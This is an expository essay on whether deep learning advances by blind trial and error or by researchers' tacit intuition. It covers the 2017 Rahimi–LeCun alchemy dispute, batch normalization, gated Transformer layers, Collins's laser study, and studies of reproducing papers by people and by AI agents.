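# Tacit Researcher Intuition in Trial-and-Error Machine Learning

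## Trial and error, understanding and tacit knowledge

Deep learning is the branch of machine learning that produced today's chatbots, image generators and translation programs. It uses neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose output depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program finds the weights. Researchers improve the field's methods largely by changing something about the network or its training, running the program again and checking the score.

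Critics have long complained that deep learning proceeds by trial and error without understanding, and in 2017 the complaint became a public quarrel when a prominent researcher likened the field to alchemy. A common reply is that experienced researchers understand a good deal that they cannot fully put into words. On this view, they have a feel for which ideas are worth testing, and it keeps them from wasting months on the rest. If this is right, "trial and error" leaves out much of what makes deep learning work, and anyone who wants to build an automated researcher (an AI system that proposes, runs and interprets experiments with little or no human direction) would have to supply the same feel or a substitute for it.

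### Why most experiments never run

Suppose a researcher thinks that a new way of feeding photographs to a network will help it classify them. She keeps everything else the same: the layout of the network, the collection of photographs, and the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate (how far the weights move at each correction). Training begins from random weights. The program passes a small batch of photographs through the network, measures how wrong the answers are, works out which direction to move each weight to reduce the error, and moves them all slightly. It repeats this many thousands of times. The researcher then scores the trained network on photographs not used in training and compares the score with that of a network trained the same way without the new idea. The random starting weights shift the score a little, so a careful researcher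 repeats both runs several times before she trusts a small difference. If her idea has several parts, she may also run ablations, removing one part at a time to see what it contributed.

All that work tests one idea at one group of settings. Ten hyperparameters with five plausible values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. At an hour per run, a single machine would need about 1,100 years to try them all, and an eleventh hyperparameter would multiply that time by five. These are only the settings of a fixed design, and there is no natural list of possible changes to the design itself. A person or procedure therefore has to choose which very few of the possible experiments to run.

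Understanding-free search means trying variations chosen without regard to their chance of success, keeping whatever scores best, building on it, and repeating. People who hold that progress needs no understanding think this can work, given enough variations. Natural selection is the obvious precedent, since it produced eyes long before anyone understood optics.

The claim answers a well-known argument that AI progress will slow as the problems grow more complex. In a 2011 article, the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves described a "complexity brake", in which each advance in understanding reveals something harder to understand. This difficulty would not slow progress that does not depend on understanding.

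Allen and Greaves anticipated part of this answer. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, summarizes their article in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*. According to the summary, the article considered three routes to human-level software: a detailed science of the brain, a copy of a brain, or something equivalent built from scratch. Cannon (2011) took the copying route in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*, replying that scanners let people simulate systems they do not understand. Allen and Greaves had already objected that even a good scan is useless without knowledge of how the parts behave. Trial and error in machine learning belongs to the from-scratch route, where they thought the brake would also operate. The disagreement is therefore about whether search can replace insight on that route, and AI Impacts judged that the article offered too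 little evidence about rates of progress to settle it.

### What "blind" means

The classic general statement of this claim comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who argued in 1960 that all gains in knowledge come from blind variation and selective retention, meaning that people generate trials and keep the ones that work. A trial is blind, in his sense, if nobody chose it for its likelihood of success. Campbell wrote that a correct trial is "no more likely to occur at any one point in a series" than at another, and no more likely than an incorrect one. This wording does not fully settle what "blind" means. Simonton (2022) concedes in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* that Campbell gave examples and a few criteria instead of the definition he needed, and later tried to replace "blind" with "unjustified".

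*Darwinian 'blind' hypothesis formation revisited* (Kronfeldner, 2009) separates three properties of variation that the debate had conflated. Kronfeldner calls variation random if all variants are equally likely, undirected if the factors that decide which variants survive have no influence on which variants appear, and unjustified if nobody knows in advance whether the trial will prove worthwhile. Biologists mean "undirected" when they call mutation blind. This does not require equal odds, because some stretches of a genome mutate more often than others for reasons unrelated to any benefit.

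On that last reading, almost every deep learning experiment is blind, since a researcher who already knew the result would not run it. This makes the claim true but nearly trivial. It is informative only if "blind" means undirected. A program that picks learning rates at random makes undirected trials, while a researcher who tries a particular learning rate because similar networks trained well with it makes a directed one, even if it fails. Random sampling within a range chosen by an expert, which is common in practice, combines the two. Kronfeldner holds that scientists form hypotheses in a guided way, and that both camps accept most of the facts but disagree about whether the Darwinian label fits them.

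Simonton, the theory's most prolific defender, treats foresight as a matter of degree. He describes an idea by three numbers between 0 and 1: *p*, how readily it comes to mind; *u*, how useful it turns out to be; and *v*, how much the person knew beforehand about its usefulness. Ignorance is *v* = 0, an educated guess is about 0.5, and full expertise is 1. The "sightedness" of the idea is the product *s* = *p* × *u* × *v*. In one of his examples, *p* = 0.1, *u* = 0.9 and *v* = 0.5, so *s* = 0.045. This idea works, and its inventor had an informed hunch about it, but it counts as nearly blind, mostly because it did not come to mind readily. For choosing experiments, *v* alone seems the better measure, because the candidates may already be listed and the question is whether anyone can tell the good ones from the bad.

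### The reply from hidden intuition

The reply is that an experienced researcher's *v* is well above zero, and that she often cannot say why. The idea is much older than deep learning. Popova's *On Scientific Taste* quotes the Cambridge animal pathologist W. I. B. Beveridge, who wrote in 1957 that a scientist with taste feels that a line of work is "worth following, perhaps without knowing why". Beveridge thought that training and reading could cultivate this taste. People who appeal to taste sometimes overlook his further point that only the results can show how reliable it is.

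Machine learning researchers use "research judgment" or "research taste" to mean skill at choosing problems, choosing experiments and interpreting their results. Much of this skill is pruning, which means rejecting candidate experiments before running them. A researcher who prunes well may look just like someone working by trial and error, because observers can't see the experiments she rejected.

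Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, made the standard case that people often have such skills without being able to explain them. In *Personal Knowledge* (1958), he gave the example of a cyclist who starts to fall to one side and steers towards that side to stay upright. For a given tilt, the curvature of the path she needs is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Hardly any cyclist knows this rule, and learning it would not keep a beginner upright. Polanyi later summarized his view by saying that we can know more than we can tell. Tacit knowledge, in this sense, is knowledge that a person shows in what she does well but cannot fully put into words or rules. The sociologist Harry Collins later divided it into kinds according to what prevents people from explaining it.

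Polanyi's argument implies that deep learning researchers could have tacit intuition, but it does not establish that any of them do. A cyclist gets feedback within a second, thousands of times over, while someone choosing large training runs may see a few dozen results a year, with many things changed between runs.

The claim and the reply also conflict less than they seem to. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, a page from the Principia Cybernetica Project, grants that people facing a practical problem have expectations about what will work, but adds that earlier trial and error left those expectations in memory. Campbell said something similar about rules of thumb in problem-solving programs. In a passage that *Blind Variation as Heuristics that May Fail?* quotes, he called useful selectivity "already achieved wisdom of a more general sort", and warned that a rule which is only partly true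 will exclude some unusual solutions. A defender of blind search can therefore accept that today's researcher has excellent intuition and still say that it came from earlier search. That may well be correct as history, but it gives little help to someone who can do fifty runs this month and has to use whatever wisdom is already available.

### Explaining, predicting and acting well

Part of the dispute comes from the word "understanding", which covers several abilities. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, lists three ways to demonstrate it: dealing successfully with a thing, anticipating how it will behave, and explaining it. A deep learning researcher deals successfully with a network when she sees the error spike during training and rescues the run by lowering the learning rate. She anticipates the network's behavior when she correctly predicts which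 of two untested changes will score higher. To explain it, she would have to say why the change helps and what would have happened if the network had been deeper or the data noisier.

A researcher can have some of these abilities without the others. Ylikoski notes that tacit understanding may let someone intervene and predict without being able to make the knowledge explicit, though he holds that science requires explicit understanding as well. Two people can therefore both be right when one says that deep learning advances without understanding, meaning that nobody can explain the methods, and the other says that good researchers understand what they are doing, meaning that they predict well. The objection that researchers rely on hidden intuition challenges only the stronger version of the first claim, that progress needs no foresight of any kind.

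Henk de Regt, a Dutch philosopher of science, goes further and makes skill central to understanding. In *Scientific understanding truth or dare*, he identifies understanding with the ability to use a theory to generate predictions about a system, and drops the requirement that the theory be true. The theory must instead be intelligible, which, he argues in *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, depends on whether scientists have the skills to use it fruitfully. A rough and false picture of how networks learn could therefore still support an intuitive researcher's understanding if it yields good predictions. But the skill de Regt describes is skill with a theory. A researcher's ability to pick approaches that work without any theory is valuable, but it would probably not qualify as scientific understanding on his account.

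Feeling that one understands is different from having any of these abilities. Ylikoski draws on experiments by the psychologist Frank Keil and his colleagues, who asked people to rate how well they understood how various devices work. The participants then wrote out explanations, answered diagnostic questions and read an expert's account, and re-rated their original knowledge after each step. Their ratings fell sharply. People mainly overestimated how well they could explain things, and judged their knowledge of facts and procedures fairly well. Keil's subjects were ordinary people, but Ylikoski hypothesizes that the same is true of scientists, because they rely on the same cognitive abilities and usually have no expert answer to check their own against. If he is right, there is more reason to doubt a researcher's account of why her method works than her sense that she can get it to work.

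### A thousand candidates and fifty runs

Choosing experiments at random gives a baseline for judging how much a modest ability to predict their results would help. If 20 of 1,000 candidate experiments would succeed and researchers can run only 50, choosing at random finds 50 × 20/1,000 = 1 success on average.

An imperfect judge who looks at each candidate before it runs can improve the results. If she passes 70% of the good candidates and 20% of the bad ones, her shortlist contains 14 good and 196 bad candidates. Fifty runs drawn at random from that shortlist would find about 3.3 successes (50 × 14/210), while random choice without her would need about 167 runs to find as many. The chance of finding nothing falls even more, from about 35% to about 2%.

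| Judge | Shortlist | Good ones on it | Average successes in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 1,000 | 20 | 1.0 |
| Passes 70% of good, 20% of bad | 210 | 14 | 3.3 |
| Passes 100% of good, 20% of bad | 216 | 20 | 4.6 |
| Passes 70% of good, 10% of bad | 112 | 14 | 6.3 |

When successes are rare, rejecting more of the bad candidates helps more than recognising every good one. The judge in the last row misses six of the twenty successes but still does better than the judge who misses none. Pruning also has a drawback, which illustrates Campbell's warning about partial truths. The six missed successes never get a run, however large the budget, unless somebody goes back to the rejects. From 700 runs upward, random choice does at least as well as a judge who sticks to her shortlist.

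The numbers are invented, but any judge who passes good candidates at a higher rate than bad ones saves runs compared with choosing at random. This saving doesn't show whether the judge knows why her choices succeed, since a written checklist or a program fitted to old results would save the same number of runs with the same pass rates.

### Skill, luck and compute

We have a real researcher's record of successes but don't know their pass rate. A good record has at least three possible explanations, one of which is skill of the kind just described.

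Another is luck that researchers later remember as insight. If 1,000 researchers each chose their 50 runs at random from the imaginary list, about 15 of them would find four or more successes, which is more than the skilled judge finds on average. Those 15 would be the ones invited to describe their intuitions. They might do so honestly, since people easily remember the hunches that worked and forget the ones that didn't.

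The remaining explanation is compute. A laboratory that chooses at random but has the compute for 167 runs will produce as many successes as the judge with 50. Simonton proposed a similar rule, the "equal-odds rule", on which people who make more attempts have more successes in total, but their success rate per attempt is uncorrelated with how many attempts they make. Later studies challenged the rule, and Simonton now thinks it misleadingly extrapolates Campbell's theory from single thoughts to whole published works. The rule concerns creative careers in general, so it cannot show that compute explains reputations in machine learning, but it does show why a count of successes is poor evidence of judgment when nobody has counted the attempts. The explanations can also reinforce one another, since an early lucky result may bring a researcher a bigger budget, which leads to more results.

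Published papers make it harder to tell skill from luck or compute. Khosrowi observes in *Automating Pursuitworthiness* that the literature is a heavily filtered sample, containing the research that people carried out and published but not the ideas they considered and dropped. Those dropped ideas are the ones that would show pruning. To rule out luck, someone has to record the judge's choices before the results arrive, then count the misses as well as the hits. Every competitor also needs the same number of runs, so that extra compute isn't mistaken for skill.

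## The 2017 dispute over whether machine learning is alchemy

In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi said in an award speech at NeurIPS (then called NIPS), one of the field's main conferences, that machine learning had become alchemy. He complained that the field relied more and more on techniques that worked well but that nobody could explain. NeurIPS records the "test of time" award as going to Rahimi and Benjamin Recht for a 2007 paper on random features, a way to approximate an older and mathematically tidier family of learning methods with less computation.

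Rahimi and Recht meant "alchemy" more mildly than many listeners took it. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), posted the following week, they wrote that they had used the word for a way of working that produces practical results, not as an insult. They wanted rigor, by which they meant better experiments more than better mathematics. They thought too many machine learning researchers tried things until something worked and reported the score, rather than running controlled experiments, as an experimental physicist would, to find out why a system behaves as it does.

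Rahimi and Recht's talk had described a training run that failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers, which seemed to show how fragile the standard training method is. A colleague then found that the new rounding had changed a setting of Adam, a popular training algorithm, from 0.999 to 1, causing the program to divide by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was an ordinary software bug, but they stood by two other cases in which merely adding numbers in a different order led to a very different training result.

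The addendum also describes how practitioners adjust the design of a network until the usual training algorithms can fit it. A faster algorithm may then do worse on new data, because people chose the designs to suit the old one. If this is right, some of an experienced researcher's intuition about what works is specific to designs and algorithms that were developed together, and it could mislead her when either changes.

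### LeCun's reply

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Facebook at the time, called the alchemy charge insulting and wrong. He argued in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that useful artefacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them. The telescope preceded optics, the steam engine preceded thermodynamics, and the airplane preceded aerodynamics. He said this happens because theorists naturally study simple things, and take on a complicated one only when it has become practically important.

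LeCun worried about what happens when a field insists on theory first. Neural networks had no guarantee that training would converge on a good solution, and he blamed this attitude for researchers abandoning them for more than ten years despite ample evidence that they worked. Researchers moved to methods with proofs, and his list of these included "random feature methods", the subject of the prize-winning paper. He compared these researchers to someone who looks for lost keys under a street light despite knowing they dropped them elsewhere. *Looking for car keys under the streetlight*, a theorist's blog post of February 2018, accepts much of this but points out that someone who wants to map the terrain, rather than find the keys, does well to start where the light is good.

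LeCun's examples are good evidence that inventors can do without a theory, but much weaker evidence that they can do without foresight. James Watt, whom LeCun mentions, worked long before thermodynamics, but he built a separate condenser because he had noticed how much steam existing engines wasted reheating a cold cylinder. That observation gave him a roughly correct reason to try a separate condenser before other changes.

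The dispute resumed in 2023 when, according to VentureBeat, the machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert objected that past engineers built on natural science whose mechanisms they understood, as dam builders do. LeCun's account of the history is nearly the opposite, and he seems to have the better case on the steam engine. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, had compared training to alchemy that year, but he was referring to the finished network, which he said one could study for years. A researcher could fail to understand the network she ends up with and still judge well which training run to try.

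### "One of pedagogy"

In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that alchemical approaches matter because they speed the field up and fix immediate problems. He called the problem "one of pedagogy", not a lack of theory, and suggested that LeCun had probably become so good at building deep models because he had "run more experiments than almost any of us". Newcomers lack that experience, and what the experts do looks like magic to them because experts talk about whole models and seldom about small parts that newcomers could understand one at a time.

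Ali Rahimi, who had called the field alchemy, wrote that he deeply respected people who "quickly build intuitions in their head" and then build systems that work, and he counted LeCun and several Google colleagues among them. But he complained that they kept those intuitions in their heads. He asked them for "pedagogical nuggets", meaning simple experiments and simple theorems, so that everyone else could approach their productivity.

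Rahimi's concession is some evidence, since he was a critic with little reason to flatter the methods. But it was also a courteous reply in a public argument, and nobody had counted LeCun's failures. "He ran more experiments" is ambiguous too. Rahimi plainly meant that the experiments taught LeCun to choose better ones, but they also gave him more chances to succeed by luck.

Rahimi's request for nuggets assumes that an expert can break her intuition down into simple experiments. If she can, her intuition is knowledge that she has not yet put into words but may be able to with some effort. Polanyi's cyclist illustrates that this does not work for every skill, so Rahimi may have been right about some of LeCun's skill and wrong about the rest. Some people have tried to supply the nuggets. *An Alchemist's Notes on Deep Learning*, last updated in November 2025, is a set of notes with small experiments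 that readers can run themselves. An October 2025 piece on the same site takes modern training algorithms apart to see which components matter.

### Folklore and a stripped-down translator

The dispute reached a wider public in May 2018, when Matthew Hutson reported on it for *Science*. François Chollet, a Google researcher who wrote a widely used deep learning library, told him that people in the field relied on "folklore and magic spells". Folklore in this sense is almost the opposite of tacit skill, because it is easy to put into words. A researcher can copy a rule such as "use this learning rate" without knowing when it will fail. An observer may not be able to tell that researcher from one who is exercising judgment until the problem changes.

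Rahimi and several colleagues had presented a paper that spring with examples of the problem, and Hutson retold one. Other researchers had removed most of the complexity from a leading translation program, and the simpler version translated English into German and French better and more efficiently. The original program's builders evidently did not know what the extra parts contributed. Rahimi recommended routine ablations so that authors learn what each part contributes before they publish.

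The description fits the Transformer. Researchers developed this network design for translation in 2017, according to the University of Edinburgh, and today's language models use it. If that is the program in question, the example is evidence both for and against researchers' intuition. The earlier builders had a poor sense of which parts mattered, but someone else guessed that a translator could work without machinery that nearly everyone considered essential, and used a good deal of compute to test the guess. Any ablation depends on such a guess, because a person must first decide that a part is worth removing.

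### Batch normalization

The talk's best-known example was batch normalization, a technique used in most deep networks by 2017. Rahimi meant to say that it works amazingly well in practice, but left the sentence out because of stage panic, according to the addendum.

The procedure itself is simple arithmetic. Take one neuron and a batch of four photographs, and suppose that the neuron's weighted sums for them are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their mean is 5 and their variance is also 5. Batch normalization subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, about 2.24, which gives −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. It then multiplies each result by a number γ and adds a number β, both of which training adjusts along with the weights:

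*y* = γ(*x* − μ)/√(σ² + ε) + β

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the batch, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Setting γ = 2.24 and β = 5 restores the original four values, so the network can undo the normalization wherever it does harm. After training, fixed averages replace the batch mean and variance, because otherwise the label for a photograph would depend on the other photographs in its batch.

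In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced the technique and gave a clear reason for it. Each layer of a network learns from the output of the layers below. Those layers change at every training step, so the layer above must keep adjusting to a drift in its inputs, which they named internal covariate shift. Researchers already knew that a network trains faster if its inputs have mean 0 and variance 1, and Ioffe and Szegedy proposed normalizing the inputs to every layer inside the network in the same way. With this change, a leading image classifier reached its old accuracy in one fourteenth of the training steps and then exceeded it.

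That speed-up is excellent evidence that the method works, but rather poor evidence for the proposed reason, because many other explanations would predict it equally well. In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the reason directly. They trained three versions of an image network on a standard collection of small photographs: one without batch normalization, one with it, and one with it plus random noise added straight after each normalization. The mean and spread of the noise changed at every step, so the layers above received very unstable inputs. If batch normalization helped by stabilizing inputs, the noisy network should have trained badly. Instead, it trained almost as well as the normal batch-normalized network and much better than the plain one, although its inputs were less stable than the plain network's.

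One could object that the next normalization layer removes some of the noise, which might also help explain why the same noise stopped the plain network from training at all. But Santurkar and colleagues also made a measurement that does not depend on adding noise. They computed the correction that a layer's weights were about to receive, updated all the layers below it, and computed the correction again. A large difference means that the changes below have disrupted the layer's task. Networks with batch normalization showed as much of this disruption as plain ones, and often more. In a 25-layer network without nonlinearities, the plain version showed almost no disruption, while the two corrections were nearly unrelated in the normalized version, which still trained far better.

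Their alternative explanation concerns the shape of the error. In a plain network, the direction that training computes for moving the weights can be badly out of date after a short step. Batch normalization makes the error surface smoother, so the direction stays reliable for longer and the program can take larger steps. Early in training, the gap between the two networks in how well this direction held up was close to a factor of a hundred. Santurkar and colleagues also proved a bound for a single layer. If *g* is the gradient of the error with respect to one neuron's *m* outputs in a batch, ŷ the normalized outputs and **1** a list of ones, then the gradient *ĝ* in the normalized network satisfies

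‖*ĝ*‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) · (‖*g*‖² − ⟨**1**, *g*⟩²/*m* − ⟨*g*, ŷ⟩²/*m*)

The two subtracted terms are the part of the gradient that would shift all the outputs up or down together and the part that would stretch them. Normalization cancels both changes, which leaves a smaller and better-behaved gradient.

Santurkar and colleagues then tried other normalizations that do not hold the mean and variance of the inputs steady. These produced larger shifts than a plain network has, but worked about as well as batch normalization. They concluded that the benefit of batch normalization "might be somewhat serendipitous". They thanked Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft, and their noise test is the kind of simple experiment the two had asked for.

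### Intuition with a wrong theory, or luck with a story

Ioffe and Szegedy's paper suggests that they reasoned their way to their method, rather than getting lucky and making up a reason afterwards. They extended a known fact about a network's inputs to its inner layers, which makes the trial a directed one in Kronfeldner's sense. When they first tried normalizing outside the gradient calculation, the model blew up. They worked out that training kept increasing a constant that the normalization then subtracted, so the constant grew forever and the error never changed. They fixed this by making the normalization part of the network. They could diagnose the failure because they understood a good deal about how normalization behaves, whatever they got wrong about why it helps.

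A single famous success could still be luck. *Alchemy, Rigour and Engineering*, a blog post written in response to the talk and to LeCun, compares getting a new deep learning idea to work with testing many hypotheses at once, because researchers run many variations and report the one that behaves as they hoped. The post also argues that it is a problem when a method works for reasons other than the stated ones. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) similarly calls for papers to offer intuitions but clearly separate them from conclusions supported by evidence.

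The explanation matters in practice because researchers use it to decide which experiments to skip. A researcher who believed that normalization helped only by stabilizing inputs would have wrongly rejected the alternative normalizations without running them. A correct hunch with a false explanation is good enough for the first experiment, but the explanation may be a bad guide to later ones.

Recent work mostly sides with Santurkar and colleagues. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) treats smoothing as the better explanation and the easier one to test, but calls the two views complementary. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) adds that subtracting the mean has the unintended effect of stopping weights from drifting steadily negative, a problem likely to return in newer networks whose normalization omits that step. *Introduction to Computer Vision*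 (2026) still teaches that later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target", and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) also presents batch normalization as a cure for internal covariate shift. That explanation is still being taught eight years after the experiments against it, which closely resembles the folklore Chollet described.

### Divine benevolence

Noam Shazeer, a Google researcher and one of the Transformer's inventors, dispensed with the story altogether. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, changed the part of the Transformer that processes each word separately. The standard version multiplies the word's list of numbers *x* by a table of weights, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second table. The gated version computes two products, *xW* and *xV*, passes one of them through a nonlinear function *f*, and multiplies the two together entry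 by entry before the final table:

output = (*f*(*xW*) ⊗ *xV*)*W*₂

The extra table would have made the network bigger, so he cut the width of this part from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep its size and computation the same. He tried five versions that differed only in *f*, including one with no nonlinear function. The scores below measure how badly each network filled in missing stretches of text, so lower is better.

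| Version | Gated? | Score after full training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU (standard) | No | 1.677 |
| GELU | No | 1.679 |
| Swish | No | 1.683 |
| GLU | Yes | 1.663 |
| Bilinear (no *f*) | Yes | 1.648 |
| ReGLU | Yes | 1.645 |
| SwiGLU | Yes | 1.636 |
| GEGLU | Yes | 1.633 |

All five gated versions beat all three ungated ones. Shazeer offered no explanation, joking that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

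Shazeer needed no judgment to choose among the five, since he could run them all. Any judgment he used went into deciding to try gates, an idea he took from a 2016 paper on language modeling. Not every change helps. In the 2021 retest *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, gated versions again beat the standard network, while two other replacements for its nonlinear function, ELU and SeLU, made it clearly worse. Shazeer's record, which includes the Transformer itself, makes pure luck less plausible, though it leaves out his failures.

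A partial explanation came six years later. In *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied very wide two-layer networks, where the mathematics is manageable. In these networks, the number of training steps needed to reach a given error grows in proportion to a condition number κ, the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix that describes how learning from one example affects the others. For *n* random training examples with *d* numbers each, they showed that κ grows like *n*/*d* in the ungated network and only like *n*/*d*² in the gated one, which should therefore train faster. In their experiments, including some on a small language model, gating sped up training but did little to narrow the gap between performance on training data and on new data. The proof assumes random inputs and a two-layer network, which is much simpler than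 a modern language model. Builders of open language models had already made SwiGLU their usual choice when the paper appeared.

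## Skill that written papers do not pass on

When Ali Rahimi asked leading researchers to turn their intuitions into simple experiments, he assumed that experts can write down what they know if they make the effort. Physicists had unintentionally tested much the same assumption around 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how seven British laboratories learned, or failed to learn, to build a new kind of laser that most British physicists had first read about in a magazine.

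### Copying a laser

A gas laser needs an even electrical discharge through its gas, but at ordinary air pressure the current tends to collapse into an arc. The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser avoids this by sending the current across the beam in pulses too short for an arc to form. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it two years later. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

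Nobody Collins interviewed had built the laser from written sources alone, although several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or exchanged staff with one. Interviewees described two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser, and both failed. Even after a first visit to a successful laboratory, others often failed and had to go back, and one group gave up after building what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser.

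Much of what a visitor picked up was mundane. In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins gave the example of a big, heavy capacitor. Someone working from the circuit diagram naturally puts it on the bench. This makes the wire to the top electrode too long, and the extra inductance stops the laser from working. People who have visited another laboratory build a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

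Builders could also waste months on requirements that did not matter. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A group that tried to follow the equations found the job impossible. Another British group built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail as electrodes.

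The experts themselves did not always know which details mattered. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory realised that another group's success depended on the inductance of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. He said that only his previous experience let him see this. One builder had four theories of how the laser worked, all contradicting each other. He was rather like the inventors of batch normalization, who got their method to work but were wrong about why it helped.

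Not all of the missing knowledge was hard to express, though. Some scientists saw the other laboratories as competitors, so they answered questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. A member of the Canadian laboratory said that an article always contains enough to show you have done the work, but never enough for anyone else to do it. Collins also warned that a new experimental technique probably suited his argument unusually well. His study is strong evidence that papers leave out knowledge a builder needs, but it does not show how much of that knowledge was impossible to write down.

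### Relational, somatic and collective knowledge

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins later admitted that his earlier writings had not distinguished three kinds of tacit knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because its holder is keeping it secret or does not realise that the learner needs to hear it. Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as a cyclist's balance, which scientists can in principle describe even if the cyclist can't. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it by living in that community. For instance, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable is a social judgment.

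He thinks people can in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but can't do so with collective knowledge "as far as we can foresee". He also says much of the knowledge the laser builders lacked was relational. The three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to the learner, so a researcher who can't explain a choice may not know which kind she is using.

A program could learn relational knowledge from any record of what the paper left out, such as code, configuration files or emails. Machine learning involves little bodily skill. The nearest equivalent is probably the ability, learned through practice, to see when a training run is going wrong, and the curves that a researcher watches are already data that a program can read.

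Collective knowledge is harder. It includes a sense of which comparisons are fair and which surprising results deserve another week of work. Collins asks whether anyone can state this knowledge, but a program that learns from examples does not need it stated. Given enough examples, it might pick up conventions that no member of the community could write down. It could still go wrong when the conventions change, because its examples would all predate the change.

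Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, used this division to design a program that writes a method's code from the paper describing it. The program looks for relational knowledge in the code of papers that the target paper cites, and works out which parts it can reuse and which it must adapt. For what they call somatic knowledge, it runs its draft and corrects it using the error messages and scores. For collective knowledge, it reproduces clusters of similar papers and extracts the practices that recur. On 40 test papers, the performance of its code differed from that of the official code by about 10% on average.

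This is a good result, but their definitions leave out the hardest cases, where no record reveals the knowledge. They count a decision as tacit only if the program cannot determine it from the paper but can from all the extra material. Their "somatic" category covers choices such as the training schedule, which have nothing to do with bodies.

### Rebuilding 255 papers

*A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (Raff, 2019) is the closest thing machine learning has to the laser study. Raff analysed his own attempts to implement 255 papers, published between 1984 and 2017, without looking at the authors' code. He counted a paper as reproduced if his own code confirmed at least three quarters of its claims, allowing for small differences. He reproduced 162 of them, or 63.5%.

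| Group of papers | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 162 of 255 | 64% |
| Raff asked the authors and got a reply | 22 of 26 | 85% |
| Raff asked the authors and got no reply | 1 of 24 | 4% |
| Raff did not ask the authors | 139 of 205 | 68% |
| He could implement the method after one reading | 45 of 45 | 100% |
| He needed six or more readings | 14 of 75 | 19% |
| Hyperparameters stated | 138 of 192 | 72% |
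| Hyperparameters not stated | 21 of 55 | 38% |
| Deep learning papers | 27 of 28 | 96% |

Raff succeeded in reproducing papers far more often when their authors replied to him. The replies may have supplied what the papers lacked. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the reproducibility program of the 2019 NeurIPS conference, offers another explanation, that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help. It adds that large replication studies in other disciplines found no similar improvement when the original authors took part. People who answer emails may also write clearer papers, and clarity was the factor most strongly related to success in Raff's data.

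Raff seems to have written to authors mostly about papers he was struggling to reproduce, since he often asked for missing details. If so, he had already failed to reproduce many of the 26 papers on his own before getting a reply, which makes it more likely that the replies helped. But he might have reproduced some of them eventually anyway, and he suggests that getting a reply may simply have motivated him to keep going. He did not check whether replies still mattered among equally readable papers. A cleaner test would collect authors' answers first, then show the person reproducing the papers the answers for only a random half of them.

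Even if the replies account for the whole difference, they could only have contained what authors can put in an email. Raff listed, from memory, ambiguous notation and missing steps, gradients and hyperparameters as the main reasons for his failures. These are relational gaps in Collins's sense. An author who fills them shows that her paper was incomplete, but not that she has an intuition she can't put into words.

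The deep learning row also counts against the view that the field depends on secret craft. Raff reproduced nearly all of those papers, but only 31 of the 84 he classed as mainly theoretical. He advised against reading much into differences between topics, because he was not an expert in all of them, and good software libraries probably helped with deep learning.

Publishing the code supplies many missing details but does not fully solve the problem. *CORE-Bench* (2024) counted 28 attempts in a 2022 reproducibility challenge with both code and data available, and 10 of them reproduced the original paper only partially. *A Siren Song of Open Source Reproducibility* (2022) argues that if people can obtain a result only with the original code, the result does not show that anyone understands the method. It includes the Adam training algorithm among its examples of cases where code did not help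 understanding or even delayed it.

### AI agents with the same papers

In *PaperBench*, OpenAI researchers Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents a task much like Raff's. The agents had to replicate 20 recent machine learning papers from scratch, without using the authors' code. The researchers worked with the original authors to break the papers into 8,316 small requirements, such as running a particular comparison or matching a particular result. The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned 21.0% of the weighted credit. On three of the papers, the best of three attempts by people with machine learning PhDs reached 41.4% after 48 hours, while OpenAI's o1 model reached 26.6%.

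Starace and colleagues gave these agents an advantage that Raff lacked, a list of clarifications from each paper's authors, so the agents had answers from the start that they might otherwise have needed to request by email. The scores therefore do not quite measure what an agent can do from the published text alone. They also include credit for partial work, so 21.0% does not mean that the agent reproduced a fifth of the papers. Both models are now long out of date.

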